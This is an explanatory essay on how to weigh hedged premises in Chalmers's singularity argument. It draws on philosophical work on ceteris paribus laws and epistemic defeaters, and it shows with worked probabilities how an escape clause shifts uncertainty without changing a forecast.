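# How to weigh AI risk premises that hold only "absent defeaters"

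## What does a premise that holds "absent defeaters" claim?

A hedged premise is one that its author asserts only on condition that certain things do not happen. The words that state this condition are its escape clause. "The train gets in at six, barring delays" has one, and so does the economist's rule that, other things being equal, higher demand raises prices. Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use escape clauses. Forecasters write that machines will surpass human intelligence "absent defeaters", or that such machines will seek power "by default", because a forecast over decades depends on wars, laws and changes of mind that nobody can foresee. Such a premise covers only the cases in which nothing gets in the way, so a reader cannot tell from it alone how likely the forecast is to come true.

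### Chalmers's argument

The phrase "absent defeaters" comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) took an idea that the statistician I. J. Good had published in 1965 and set it out as premises and a conclusion. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a machine better than itself, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and it is now commonly called the "singularity".

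Chalmers uses three labels. AI is machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, stands at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human stands above a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
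3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

The conclusion is that AI++ will exist before too long, and it carries the same escape clause as the premises.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" covers all three steps together, so it also means roughly within centuries, with about one more century allowed. Chalmers chose these figures to be conservative. He thought the two later steps could reasonably be read as "within years", but he also wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, because the bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

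Forecasters now work on a much shorter timescale than Chalmers's centuries. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that he expected systems at the level of Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave even odds on human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed in July by Wiblin (2026), was more cautious. He said that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away and that self-improving AI probably will not set off an intelligence explosion. Even Ord's "more than a decade" fits within Chalmers's centuries. Chalmers has also since changed his account of the bottleneck. In *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?*, a podcast conversation transcribed by ry (2026), he attributes the revival of neural networks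 in 2012 mainly to computing power, with an architecture much like the older ones. These changes don't affect the "absent defeaters" clause, which is about what might stop the process, however fast it runs.

### How the escape clause gets in

Chalmers's main argument for the first premise shows what the clause is for. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will before long have the capacity to emulate it (simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour), and that such an emulation would be AI. If all of this is true, it follows only that people will be *able* to make AI, and there are many things people are able to do but never do.

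Chalmers defines a capacity as something its holder will exercise, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. "Absent defeaters" is shorthand for those two conditions. The first premise is therefore that humanity will be able to build AI within centuries, and that it will do so unless it lacks the motivation or circumstances are unfavourable.

The other supports take the same form. Chalmers's second argument for AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to be able to produce it faster. For the step to AI+, he relies on "extendible methods", ways of building AI that people can easily improve. Machine learning looks extendible, because designers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation by itself does not, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more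 intelligent. For the step to AI++, he relies on a "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He applies this thesis to each generation of systems in turn, each time with the qualification "absent defeaters".

### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create further intelligent systems. He rejects a broader definition, on which a defeater is anything that prevents a singularity, because it would make the conclusion nearly trivial. Almost any prediction would be true if it included the condition "unless something prevents it."

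Suppose a nuclear war in 2060 wrecks the world's laboratories and nobody ever builds AI+. The war is a defeater, so Chalmers's conclusion still stands even though superintelligence never arrives. Now suppose peace holds and research continues for centuries, but superintelligence never arrives because human intelligence is near the upper limit of what is possible. That limit is not a defeater, so his conclusion is wrong. Under the broader definition, the limit would count as a defeater too, and his conclusion could never be wrong in this way.

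The ceiling is one of a wider class of failures. In Chalmers's analysis, a singularity needs three things, any of which can fail: an ability that amplifies itself, a correlation between that ability and others that people care about, and the actual use of the ability.

Chalmers calls failures of self-amplification structural obstacles. He considers a ceiling on intelligence, a failure to take off, in which higher intelligence is possible but humans are not clever enough to build it, and diminishing returns, which he rates as perhaps the most serious. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation of machines leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence keeps rising but levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Chalmers answers that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences in what gets designed. His evidence is that Alan Turing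 designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing comparable. This is suggestive, but it is a single comparison within one species, and he grants that the issue is not trivial.

Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that grows rapidly is narrow. Machines might write better and better programs for building machines without getting any better at science or making peace. Chalmers calls the extent of the correlation between these abilities an open question.

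Only what he calls manifestation obstacles are defeaters. These are cases where the ability exists and would carry over to other abilities, but nobody uses it or gets the chance to. A critic who expects diminishing returns is therefore disputing the premises themselves. Someone who expects a worldwide ban can accept every premise and still deny that superintelligence is coming.

Chalmers sorts defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a global war, a runaway nanotechnology accident, or a shortage of energy or money. He notes that most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of resources, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last through many generations of AI+. Motivational defeaters arise when people or machines do not want more advanced AI to be built. People may lose the wish to build AI as it draws near, or governments may block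 it by legal, financial or military means. The machines may also decline to build successors, because their designers made them that way or because they work out that successors would not be in their interests.

Chalmers admits that the line between a defeater and a missing capacity is blurred. If the world cannot make enough chips for AI+, the shortage could be described as a circumstance that kept people from using their ability, or as proof that they never had it. Only the second description makes the premise false. Chalmers says the blur will not matter much for his purposes, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to put a probability on the premise, because the choice of description determines whether a shortage counts against the premise or against the absence of defeaters.

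Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious, and he thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind of defeater. He doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed, when he asked them, that the American government would not try prevention, because holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. He thinks a single AI+ that badly wanted to create greater AI+ might also overcome everyone else's reluctance, but only if it were the first, with no other AI+ systems to restrain it. Overall, he finds it "far from obvious that there will be defeaters".

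### Putting numbers on it

Chalmers gives one number of his own, a credence of "somewhere over one-half" that human-level AI will exist before 2100. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who is 80 per cent confident of something and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. A conditional credence is one's credence in a claim on the supposition that another claim is true. One finds it by setting aside every possibility in which the supposition is false, then scaling up the credences in the remaining possibilities until they sum to 1.

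An invented example shows why this matters for hedged premises. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.55 to AI arriving before 2100 with no defeater, 0.15 to AI not arriving by then even though no defeater occurs, and 0.30 to a defeater that prevents it from arriving by then. Their credence in the plain forecast, "AI before 2100", is 0.55. Their credence in the same forecast conditional on no defeater is 0.55 divided by 0.70, the total probability of no defeater, or about 0.79. Both figures describe the same opinion, but the hedged forecast sounds much more secure.

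Chalmers's "over one-half" has no escape clause attached, so it is a credence in the plain forecast. That tells us something about his view of defeaters. A defeater that holds until 2100 means no AI by 2100, so

credence in AI by 2100 = credence in AI by 2100 given no defeater × credence in no defeater.

Neither factor can exceed 1, and the product is over one half, so each factor must also be over one half. Chalmers is therefore committed to the view that defeaters probably won't stop human-level AI this century. He gives no such figure for AI+ or AI++, where the argument again needs the "absent defeaters" condition. After 26 commentaries on his paper appeared, Chalmers wrote in a reply, also titled *The Singularity*, that he was content with the limited conclusion that a singularity will come absent defeaters. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had suggested that catastrophe might well come first.

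### Another meaning of "defeater"

Philosophers of knowledge use the word "defeater" differently, and had done so for decades before Chalmers's paper. They mean information that weakens the case for a belief. John Pollock, who did much to develop the theory, distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. In the example from Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white, then sees a black one in Australia. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Suppose a wall looks grey, so I take it to be grey, and then I notice how dim the light is. The wall may still be grey, but its looking grey is no longer much of a reason to think so.

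Chalmers's defeaters are events and conditions in the world. An unforeseen war that stopped AI would be one, even though it gives nobody a reason to doubt today that AI++ is coming. Evidence that such an event is coming would be a defeater in Pollock's sense. For example, news that the major powers are about to sign and enforce a ban on advanced AI would be a rebutting defeater for the belief that AI++ is coming, because the ban would be a motivational defeater in Chalmers's sense. The discovery that an optimistic forecaster had made up the data would be an undercutting defeater, but it would have no bearing on whether anything in the world will stop AI. From here on, "defeater" alone has Chalmers's sense, and "epistemic defeater" covers both of Pollock's kinds.

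### Listed and open-ended exceptions

Escape clauses also differ in whether their exceptions can be listed. Philosophers of science encountered this with ceteris paribus laws, generalisations said to hold "other things being equal" or when nothing interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) calls such a law definite if it specifies the disturbing factors it excludes. "As are Bs, other things being equal" is then short for "As that meet condition C are Bs", and anyone who knows C can check whether it is met.

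No finite list can cover every exception to an indefinite law. Birds can fly, for example, but not if they are penguins, have broken wings, are newly hatched, or are in sealed boxes, and there are always more exceptions. Even a simple physical rule can have such exceptions. The philosophers Canfield and Lehrer considered the rule that a thread breaks when it carries more weight than its strength allows, and pointed out that a magnet might hold the weight up. One can add "and no magnet is present", but then something else might hold it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* adds that many exceptions are cases nobody has met yet, and perhaps cases nobody can imagine.

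Chalmers's clause sits between these two types. When he presented the argument as a talk, before the paper came out, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a report carried by IEET, a technology think tank, that defeaters seemed to be anything that people or nature could throw at AI. He said this reduced the argument to "X is true" unless something makes it untrue. The paper's definition is narrower because it excludes ceilings on intelligence, diminishing returns and failed correlations, though this may or may not be enough to give the premises real content. The clause is still open-ended. War, scarcity, reluctance and prohibition are examples, but "unfavourable circumstances" could include any number of others. A reader can estimate the chance of a war or a ban separately, but a credence in "no defeaters" also has to cover the defeaters that nobody has thought to list.

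## Does an escape clause leave a premise with any content?

Before Pigliucci objected to Chalmers's escape clause, philosophers of science had made the same complaint about ceteris paribus laws. One example is the economist's rule that the price of a good rises when demand for it rises and supply stays the same. As a strict law, the rule is false, because a government may cap the price or sellers may not notice the extra demand. Adding "unless something interferes" allows for these exceptions. But if "something" covers anything that could keep the price down, the rule amounts to "the price will rise unless it doesn't". No observation could count against that, and nobody could learn anything about prices from it.

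In 1993 the philosopher Marc Lange described a dilemma for hedged laws, which are either false or empty depending on how they are read. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every theory of ceteris paribus laws has to deal with this dilemma. Anyone who hedges a premise about AI has to deal with it too.

### Hempel's provisos

Lange credited the dilemma to Carl Hempel, who wrote in 1988 about what he called provisos. To predict the orbits of two stars that circle each other using Newton's laws, an astronomer has to assume that their gravitational pull on each other is the only force acting on them. There must be no friction, magnetism or radiation pressure and, Hempel added, no interference by angels or devils. This assumption, the proviso, doesn't follow from Newton's theory, so the theory alone predicts no orbit. It is also an assumption about forces, so the astronomer can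 state it only in the theory's terms, not as a report of what she sees.

Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, argue that Lange and others misread Hempel. In the two-star example, the complete proviso is that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. Because "force" in Newton's second law means total force, this proviso excludes all other influences, even supernatural ones. It is also a condition on a particular use of the law, so the law itself needs no hedge.

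AI forecasters have no quantity like total force that would let them exclude war, legislation and loss of interest in a single sentence. Economists and psychologists have the same problem, since their generalisations fail without a hedge and their lists of exceptions never seem to end.

### Completing the law

One way out of the dilemma is to treat a hedged law as an unfinished strict one. Jerry Fodor, writing about psychology, proposed that "As are Bs, ceteris paribus" is true when some further condition, added to A, guarantees B. He called this condition a completer and required that neither it nor A guarantee B by itself. For example, one psychological rule is that people who want something, and believe a certain act is the best way to get it, will try to do it. A stroke can make this rule fail. Psychologists may be unable to describe the stroke in terms of beliefs and wants, but neurologists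 can describe it in their own terms, so the completer may exist even though psychologists can't state it.

Stephen Schiffer doubted that there would be enough completers. Many different brain states can amount to wanting a drink, and it is unlikely that each has a condition that makes it guarantee the same behaviour. Fodor then relaxed the requirement, allowing a brain state to lack a completer for one law if it had completers for many other laws about the same state of mind. But Peter Mott pointed out that "thirsty people eat salt, ceteris paribus" would now count as true, because the brain states that amount to thirst have completers for plenty of good laws and so would need none for this one. Arnold Silverberg blocked this case by requiring that enough of the brain states have completers for the law in question. Earman and Roberts think this works against Mott's example, though they share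 Silverberg's own worry that "enough" is about as vague as "ceteris paribus".

A more damaging objection is that completers are too easy to find. Gerhard Schurz showed that, on accounts of this kind, "people who look to the right see a kangaroo" is a true hedged law, because in some circumstances looking to the right guarantees seeing one. Similarly, there are surely circumstances in which human-level AI would lead to superhuman AI, and others in which it would lead to a boom in beekeeping. The mere possibility of such circumstances gives us no reason to expect either outcome.

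Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey put the burden on the person who asserts the law. They compare a ceteris paribus clause to a cheque. Whoever writes it promises to explain every exception by citing some factor for which there is evidence besides the exception itself. An economist who blames a missing price rise on panic among sellers must have other evidence of the panic. This requirement rules out excuses invented after the fact, but it allows laws that connect unrelated things. Earman and Roberts's example is "all spherical bodies conduct electricity, ceteris paribus". A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other facts about rubber, such as how it behaves when heated. Every ball that fails to conduct can be explained in this way, even though being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity.

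So meeting Pietroski and Rey's demand is not enough to give a hedged law content, but it is a sensible minimum. If a forecaster cannot meet it and infers a defeater from the forecast's failure, the premise is empty.

### Shared practice and mechanisms

Lange answers that an open-ended clause has a definite meaning when its users share an understanding of what counts as a disturbance. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (2002), Lange gives the chemists' rule that a compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass, "unless the compound is like ruby or like polyoxyethylene or something like that". In ruby, chromium atoms replace aluminium atoms at random, so the share of chromium can differ by a factor of five between samples. Polyoxyethylene is a chain molecule that can have any length. A chemist who knows these facts can work out that DNA is also an exception, although it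 fits neither model exactly, because its chains vary in length, as in polyoxyethylene, and some of its subunits can replace others, as atoms do in ruby.

Lange contrasts the chemists with a man called Jones, who boasts that he can run a four-minute mile, ceteris paribus, and explains that this excludes running on a muddy track, or with a hurt leg, "or something like that". He then fails on a good track and in good health, and objects that the race took place on the third Sunday in March. Nothing he and his listeners understood beforehand makes that date an exception of the same kind as a muddy track, so his boast had no definite content.

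Earman and Roberts worry that a whole profession could behave like Jones, quietly reclassifying each awkward result as interference. They note that astrologers also say only a trained practitioner knows when the rules apply. Lange replies that no wording can prevent bad faith. Chemists who had written "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer" could still have insisted that DNA was a polymer in the original sense. They stay honest because others can give reasons against such a claim. This seems right for chemistry, where people have argued over many compounds. Forecasters of superintelligence have few agreed cases to reason from and no settled practice to appeal to. They would all count a nuclear war as a defeater, but they might disagree about a shortage of chips.

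Facts that nobody yet knows may give an escape clause the content that agreement cannot. Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, argues that a hedged causal claim is about a particular mechanism, and that the clause restricts the claim to cases where that mechanism works. The conditions it needs must be present, nothing may interfere with it, and nothing may undo its effect. Scientists can use the clause before they know what these conditions are, just as people could talk about gold before they knew what gold was made of.

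Suppose biologists believe that ravens are black, ceteris paribus, and take the discovery of a grey population as a refutation. They later learn that an industrial pollutant had blocked the birds' pigment. On Strevens's account, the grey ravens were never counterexamples, because the claim was about the natural colouring mechanism, which the pollutant had stopped from working. The claim would have been false, despite its ceteris paribus clause, if that mechanism had itself made many ravens grey.

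Strevens applies the same reasoning to a failed economic forecast. After the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation went with lower unemployment, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. In the 1970s both rose together. Strevens argues that a ceteris paribus clause would not have rescued the economists' claim. A defender could say that the relationship holds as long as people's expectations about inflation stay constant, and there is a mechanism for which that is true. But the economists were making a claim about the mechanisms that drove Western economies at the time, and that claim was false because in those economies a government that pushed up inflation also changed what people expected.

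The account works only if there is a mechanism for the claim to refer to. Victorian doctors might have said that hysteria causes insomnia, but their patients' symptoms had many unrelated causes. Strevens holds that such a claim is missing its conditions, which makes it defective rather than false. The mechanism can be unknown, but something must determine which mechanism is meant. When Henrietta Leavitt related the brightness of certain stars to the rhythm of their pulsing, she didn't know why they pulsed, but she could point to a group of them and mean "whatever makes these vary". Chalmers, writing in 2010, had no superhuman machines to point to, so he had to identify his mechanism by description, as a series of machines in which each designs a better one.

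### Tendencies and normal cases

John Stuart Mill thought that scientific laws need no exceptions. A rising balloon doesn't break the law that heavy bodies *tend* to fall, because it still has that tendency and the air overcomes it. Nancy Cartwright developed the idea into a theory of capacities. A magnet has the capacity to attract steel, whether or not the paper clip beside it moves. On this view, a law describes what things are disposed to do, and it can be true without exception. Chalmers's argument has the same structure, since he starts from a capacity to build AI and adds the conditions under which people would use it.

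But a tendency may be present and make hardly any difference. Earman and Roberts ask how citing one can explain what actually happened if, for all anyone knows, something else was stronger. Physicists can answer this because they have a rule for adding forces and can work out how much each contributes. Nobody has a similar rule for weighing commercial competition against public fear. The old problem also remains, because defining a tendency requires stating the conditions in which it would show itself, and the ceteris paribus clause left those conditions open.

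Schurz proposes that, outside physics, "ceteris paribus" means "normally", and that what is normally so must be so in most cases. We can then test a hedged law by counting cases. This rules out silly examples such as "there are no clouds in the sky, ceteris paribus", which is true if "ceteris paribus" means "if nothing brings clouds". Schurz argues that such laws exist because living things and institutions are products of selection, and would not have lasted if they hadn't worked most of the time. Most birds can fly, for example, because birds that couldn't tended to leave fewer descendants.

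A hedged claim can be good even if most cases don't fit it. Kowalenko (2011), in *The epistemology of hedged laws*, gives the example "sea turtles have long life spans, ceteris paribus". Predators eat on average 31 per cent of green turtle hatchlings within the first hour, and most sea turtles die in infancy. The claim is still good biology, because it describes how long turtles live if nothing eats them. A hedge can therefore mean "in most cases" or "when nothing gets in the way, however rarely that is", and readers can't tell which from the words alone.

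Chalmers uses "absent defeaters" in the turtle sense, so his premises would be true even if nearly every civilisation destroyed itself before building AI. He also thinks defeaters are far from certain, but that is a separate opinion. Schurz's reason for expecting the normal case to be common does not apply here, because selection has not acted on a population of civilisations and kept the ones that develop AI without disruption.

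### Can anyone test a hedged law?

In 1999, before Schurz and Strevens published the accounts described above, Earman and Roberts concluded that nobody had yet shown how scientists could test a hedged law. To test one, a scientist has to know whether other things were equal in the case at hand. If she can say what those other things are, she can write them into the law and drop the clause. Otherwise, she can't tell whether a failed prediction refutes the law or falls under the exception.

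Earman and Roberts support this by building the best account of hedged laws they can. A generalisation qualifies if scientists in the field can't produce violations of it at will, if it is at least approximately true under some conditions, and if those conditions hold in most of the intended cases. The laws of thermodynamics qualify. Heat could in principle flow from cold to hot, but physicists can show from the behaviour of molecules how unlikely that is on any visible scale, so "most" has an exact sense. But physicists don't attach "ceteris paribus" to these laws. Economists and psychologists attach it to their own generalisations, for which they can't give "most of the intended cases" an exact sense. Earman and Roberts therefore see the clause as a sign of "work in progress", marking a hunch that some similar generalisation is true.

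They do not think this discredits the social sciences. They think social scientists usually test a definite statistical claim that two things vary together in a certain population over a certain period, once certain other variables are held constant. Their example is a study of political activity among agricultural workers between 1948 and 1970, which took account of factors such as the presence of progressive urban parties nearby. A result like that can help explain events without being a law, and it needs no escape clause.

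Kowalenko uses the same kind of research to defend hedged laws. Nutrition researchers have found that women who eat nuts almost daily have a 34 per cent lower risk of coronary heart disease than women who rarely or never eat them. They used multivariate regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding the others fixed. Here the other factors included age, body mass, smoking and high blood pressure. Kowalenko proposes that "other things being equal" in such a law is short for that list. If researchers matched groups on everything in the list and the nut-eaters had no less heart disease, the result would count against the law.

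Kowalenko works through a second case in a later paper, *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*. An Australian team studying newborns' lungs began with 13 factors that might matter and found that five, including the mother's smoking, each predicted weaker lung function. With the others held constant, babies whose mothers smoked more than ten cigarettes a day still did worse. The clause in "smoking in pregnancy harms babies' lungs, ceteris paribus" stands for factors like these. In Kowalenko's view, leaving a factor out of the model implies that, on the present evidence, it doesn't matter. If new evidence leads researchers to add it, the clause's meaning changes, but that meaning is exact at each stage.

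This answers the charge of vagueness where it applies, though Earman and Roberts could fairly say that they never objected to clauses backed by a finite list. Both sides agree that people can test a hedged claim to the extent that they can say what the hedge excludes. Kowalenko's method for identifying those exclusions also requires data from hundreds or thousands of cases.

In *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (1992), the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman gave four conditions for accepting a hedged generalisation whose exceptions nobody can list in full. It should be lawlike, meaning the kind of statement that could be a law and not a coincidence. It should be reliable, so that in some class of cases it nearly always holds after allowing for known interference. It should be refinable, so that adding specific qualifications makes it hold more often or more widely. And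 it should be excusable, so that when it fails, people can usually say what interfered. Earman and Roberts reject Hausman's account of what hedged laws mean, but they see considerable merit in his reasons for believing one, including reliability.

### Chalmers's premises put to the test

Part of each of Chalmers's premises is true by definition. A capacity, in his sense, is something people will use given enough motivation and favourable circumstances, so once they have the capacity to build AI, they will build it absent defeaters. No experiment could test that step, and Pigliucci was right to that extent. But the first premise also includes the claim that people will *have* the capacity within centuries, which could be false. The claims about the capacity to get from AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++ could also be false.

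The word "enough" could still leave the premises without content. Suppose researchers try for three hundred years to build human-level AI and fail. A defender could say that they can't have wanted it enough. If the only sign of weak motivation is the failure itself, the defender is in Jones's position, and no failure could count against the premise. Pietroski and Rey's minimum requires separate evidence of weak motivation, such as falling budgets or researchers leaving the field. It would be better still to agree beforehand on how much effort is enough.

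The first premise would be false if centuries of peace, funding and determined effort produced no machine at the level of an average human. Evidence could bear on it much sooner. If an emulation of a brain were accurate in every known detail but didn't behave like a brain, that would weaken Chalmers's main argument for the premise, though engineers might still reach human-level AI by another route. If Amodei and Hassabis are right about the next few years, human-level AI will arrive and the escape clause will be unnecessary for this premise.

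The second premise would be weakened if AI reached human level and then stayed at about the level of the best humans despite decades of well-funded attempts to improve it. An early sign would be that longer training and better algorithms, which had brought steady gains up to the human level, stopped bringing them just beyond it. A treaty that forbade such training, by contrast, would leave the premise untested.

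The third premise can, in principle, be tested more exactly, because the proportionality thesis is about how the gain in one generation of machines compares with the gain in the next. If each gain is half the one before, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, intelligence soon levels off. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), it levels off much higher, at about 2.65 times the starting point. An observer who could measure the first few gains could estimate where the series was heading. But Chalmers defines AI++ by the gap between humans and mice, and there is no agreed scale for judging whether 2.65 times is far enough. This vagueness comes from the definition of superintelligence, so it would remain even if the escape clause were removed.

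The premises meet Hausman's conditions only in part. They are plausibly lawlike, since Chalmers offers reasons why one stage should produce the next. They are refinable, because replacing "absent defeaters" with "absent a world war, a ban or an economic collapse" makes them more definite. Their failures are excusable if the cause is a war or a ban, which would leave plenty of independent evidence, but less so if the cause is vague reluctance. Their reliability has not been shown. Each premise is about a transition that will happen on Earth at most once, so there are no past cases against which to check the prediction, and no data for a regression. Economists can trust the rule about demand and prices without a complete list of exceptions because they have seen it hold in many cases. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's premises has to rely entirely on the arguments for them, about emulation, extendible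 methods and proportionality.

### What to do about shortages

Chalmers's distinction between defeaters and missing capacities is blurred, which leaves a loophole. If defenders may decide after the event whether a shortage counts as a defeater or a missing capacity, they can protect the premises from a whole class of failures by calling every shortage a defeater.

Strevens's treatment of inflation and unemployment suggests how to decide what counts as a defeater. Suppose an earthquake destroys the main chip factories and AI research stops. The cause came from outside the process of machines designing better machines, so the earthquake is a defeater and the premises survive. Suppose instead that every generation of machines needs ten times as many chips as the last to make the same improvement, until the world cannot supply them. Here the process itself used up what it ran on, much as the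 inflation policy of the 1970s undid the expectations on which it depended. This shortage should count against the premises. It is a case of diminishing returns, measured in chips, which Chalmers already treats as an obstacle that would make his argument fail.

Public alarm can remain a defeater, as Chalmers intended, even if the progress of AI causes it. His claim is about the ability to design machines, not about how society will respond to them. A growing need for chips counts against the premises because it is a fact about designing machines, but voters' fear is part of society's response.

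Some shortages will have mixed causes. Chips may run short partly because each generation of AI needs more of them and partly because investors lose confidence and stop building factories. In such cases it is safer to write the resources into the premise: "If AI exists, and the world's computing capacity at least doubles every five years, AI+ will follow within decades, absent other defeaters." The figure is invented, but any figure would make this part of the open-ended clause definite. The premise is then untested if computing capacity grows more slowly than that, and false if capacity grows at least that fast, no other defeater occurs, and AI+ still doesn't arrive within decades.

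The forecaster then has to estimate separately how likely such growth is and count the risk of a shortage exactly once. If that risk has already lowered her credence in the premise, it should not also lower her credence in "no defeaters". If she leaves it out of both, her forecast will be too confident.

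## How much support does a hedged premise give its conclusion?

Someone can have excellent grounds for a hedged premise but little reason to expect the outcome it predicts, because the outcome's probability also depends on how likely a defeater is and what happens if one occurs. Let C be the predicted outcome, such as superintelligence within the period Chalmers allows, and let D mean that a defeater occurs. P(C) is the probability of C, and P(C | D) is the probability of C given D.

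### The formula and its bounds

C can come about either with a defeater or without one. These two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

P(C) = P(C and not D) + P(C and D).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applied to each term, this gives

P(C) = P(C | not D) × P(not D) + P(C | D) × P(D).

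A person who asserts "C, absent defeaters" claims that P(C | not D) is high, where D means that at least one defeater holds. Forecasting C also requires P(D) and P(C | D), which the premise doesn't provide.

Suppose a forecaster puts P(C | not D) at 0.95 and P(D) at 0.3. Then P(C and not D) is 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, and P(C and D) could be anything from 0 to 0.3. If every defeater blocks the outcome for good, P(C) is 0.665. If defeaters only delay the outcome and it is still certain to arrive in time, P(C) is 0.965. Hardly anyone would hold that last view, because it makes the outcome more likely with a defeater than without one. A forecaster who thinks defeaters make no difference should put P(C) at 0.95, and one who thinks the outcome has an even chance of surviving a defeater should put it at 0.815.

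Whether a defeater blocks or delays depends partly on the deadline. Chalmers gives the example of a nuclear war that sets back humanity's technological capacity "enormously", but people can recover from a setback. If a war in 2060 sets progress back eighty years, there will be no human-level AI by 2100, but there may well be by 2300. The second term is zero for the 2100 forecast, so the earlier calculation from Chalmers's credence in AI this century could leave it out. It could be large for a forecast about the next few centuries.

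The distance between the lowest and highest possible values of P(C) is always P(D), however good the premise is. With the premise still at 0.95, a P(D) of 0.05 leaves P(C) between about 0.90 and 0.95, while a P(D) of 0.9 leaves it anywhere between 0.095 and 0.995. The highest possible value is also the probability that the outcome or a defeater occurs, which is one natural way to read "C unless D". On that reading, the hedged claim becomes more probable as defeaters become more probable. Someone who is nearly certain that a world war is coming can therefore be nearly certain of "superintelligence unless there is a world war" without expecting superintelligence.

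Better arguments for the premise also raise the forecast less as defeaters become more likely. If defeaters always block the conclusion, raising P(C | not D) from 0.80 to 0.95 adds about 0.1 to the forecast when P(D) is 0.3, but only 0.015 when P(D) is 0.9.

### Moving an obstacle into the escape clause

The value of P(C | not D) depends on what counts as a defeater. Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. Superintelligence arrives in 600 of them. A war or other disaster stops it in 150, a ban or loss of interest in 100, a shortage of chips or money in 80, diminishing returns in 50, and some other limit in the remaining 20. (The numbers are invented, and to keep the sums simple each obstacle blocks the outcome completely.) The definition of a defeater can then be widened one step at a time:

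| What counts as a defeater | P(D) | P(C given no D) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters only | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Also bans and loss of interest | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Also shortages | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Also diminishing returns | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Anything that prevents the outcome | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The premise looks stronger with each row, and in the last row, which uses the broad definition that Chalmers rejected, it is certain but trivial. The forecast stays at 0.60 because the futures haven't changed and the uncertainty has only moved from the premise to P(D).

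When people reclassify something as a defeater, they can easily adjust only one of the two probabilities. Suppose a forecaster begins with the second row, then decides that shortages are defeaters too. She raises her confidence in the premise to 0.90, as she should, but leaves P(D) at 0.25. Her forecast rises to about 0.67, though she has learned nothing. If she instead raises P(D) to 0.33 and leaves the premise at 0.80, she counts shortages twice and her forecast falls to about 0.54. If a forecast changes when only the labels have changed, the forecaster has probably made one of these mistakes.

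### Prinz's objection and the limited conclusion

Jesse Prinz's reply to Chalmers was, in effect, about P(D). Even if the premises are right, the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, and Prinz thought a catastrophe was quite likely. Chalmers reports two reasons for this view. The first is that disease, environmental destruction or weapons may wipe us out before we build AI++. The second builds on Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings have probably created many simulated worlds. Simulated people would then far outnumber unsimulated people, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would have a motive to destroy us before we built an AI++ that could threaten them.

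Chalmers answers the second argument at some length. He expects that superintelligent beings would run millions of simulations at once, unobserved, and collect the statistics at the end, much as scientists leave programs running overnight. These simulations could be sealed well enough to pose little danger to anyone outside, so nobody would need to shut them down. He replies "Perhaps so, perhaps not" to the ordinary dangers, and settles for the limited conclusion and its escape clause.

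That is a fair reply from someone who only ever claimed a high P(C | not D). But the two factors can be linked, so that evidence for the premise is also evidence for a defeater. Prinz's simulation argument illustrates this, though the problem does not depend on simulations. The more convincing the case that machines will soon surpass us, the more reason governments have to stop them. A new result might raise P(C | not D) from 0.80 to 0.95, but cause alarm that raises P(D) from 0.3 to 0.5. If defeaters always block the conclusion, the forecast would then fall from 0.56 to 0.475.

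The limited conclusion is still useful. Chalmers wanted to make anyone who rejected the singularity say which premise they rejected, and he thought this partly worked. By his count, about seven of the 26 commentaries on his paper were wholeheartedly sceptical, and three of those addressed his arguments in detail. The conclusion also matters to people who want to prevent superintelligence, because if it is true, they can't count on research stalling by itself and would need a defeater.

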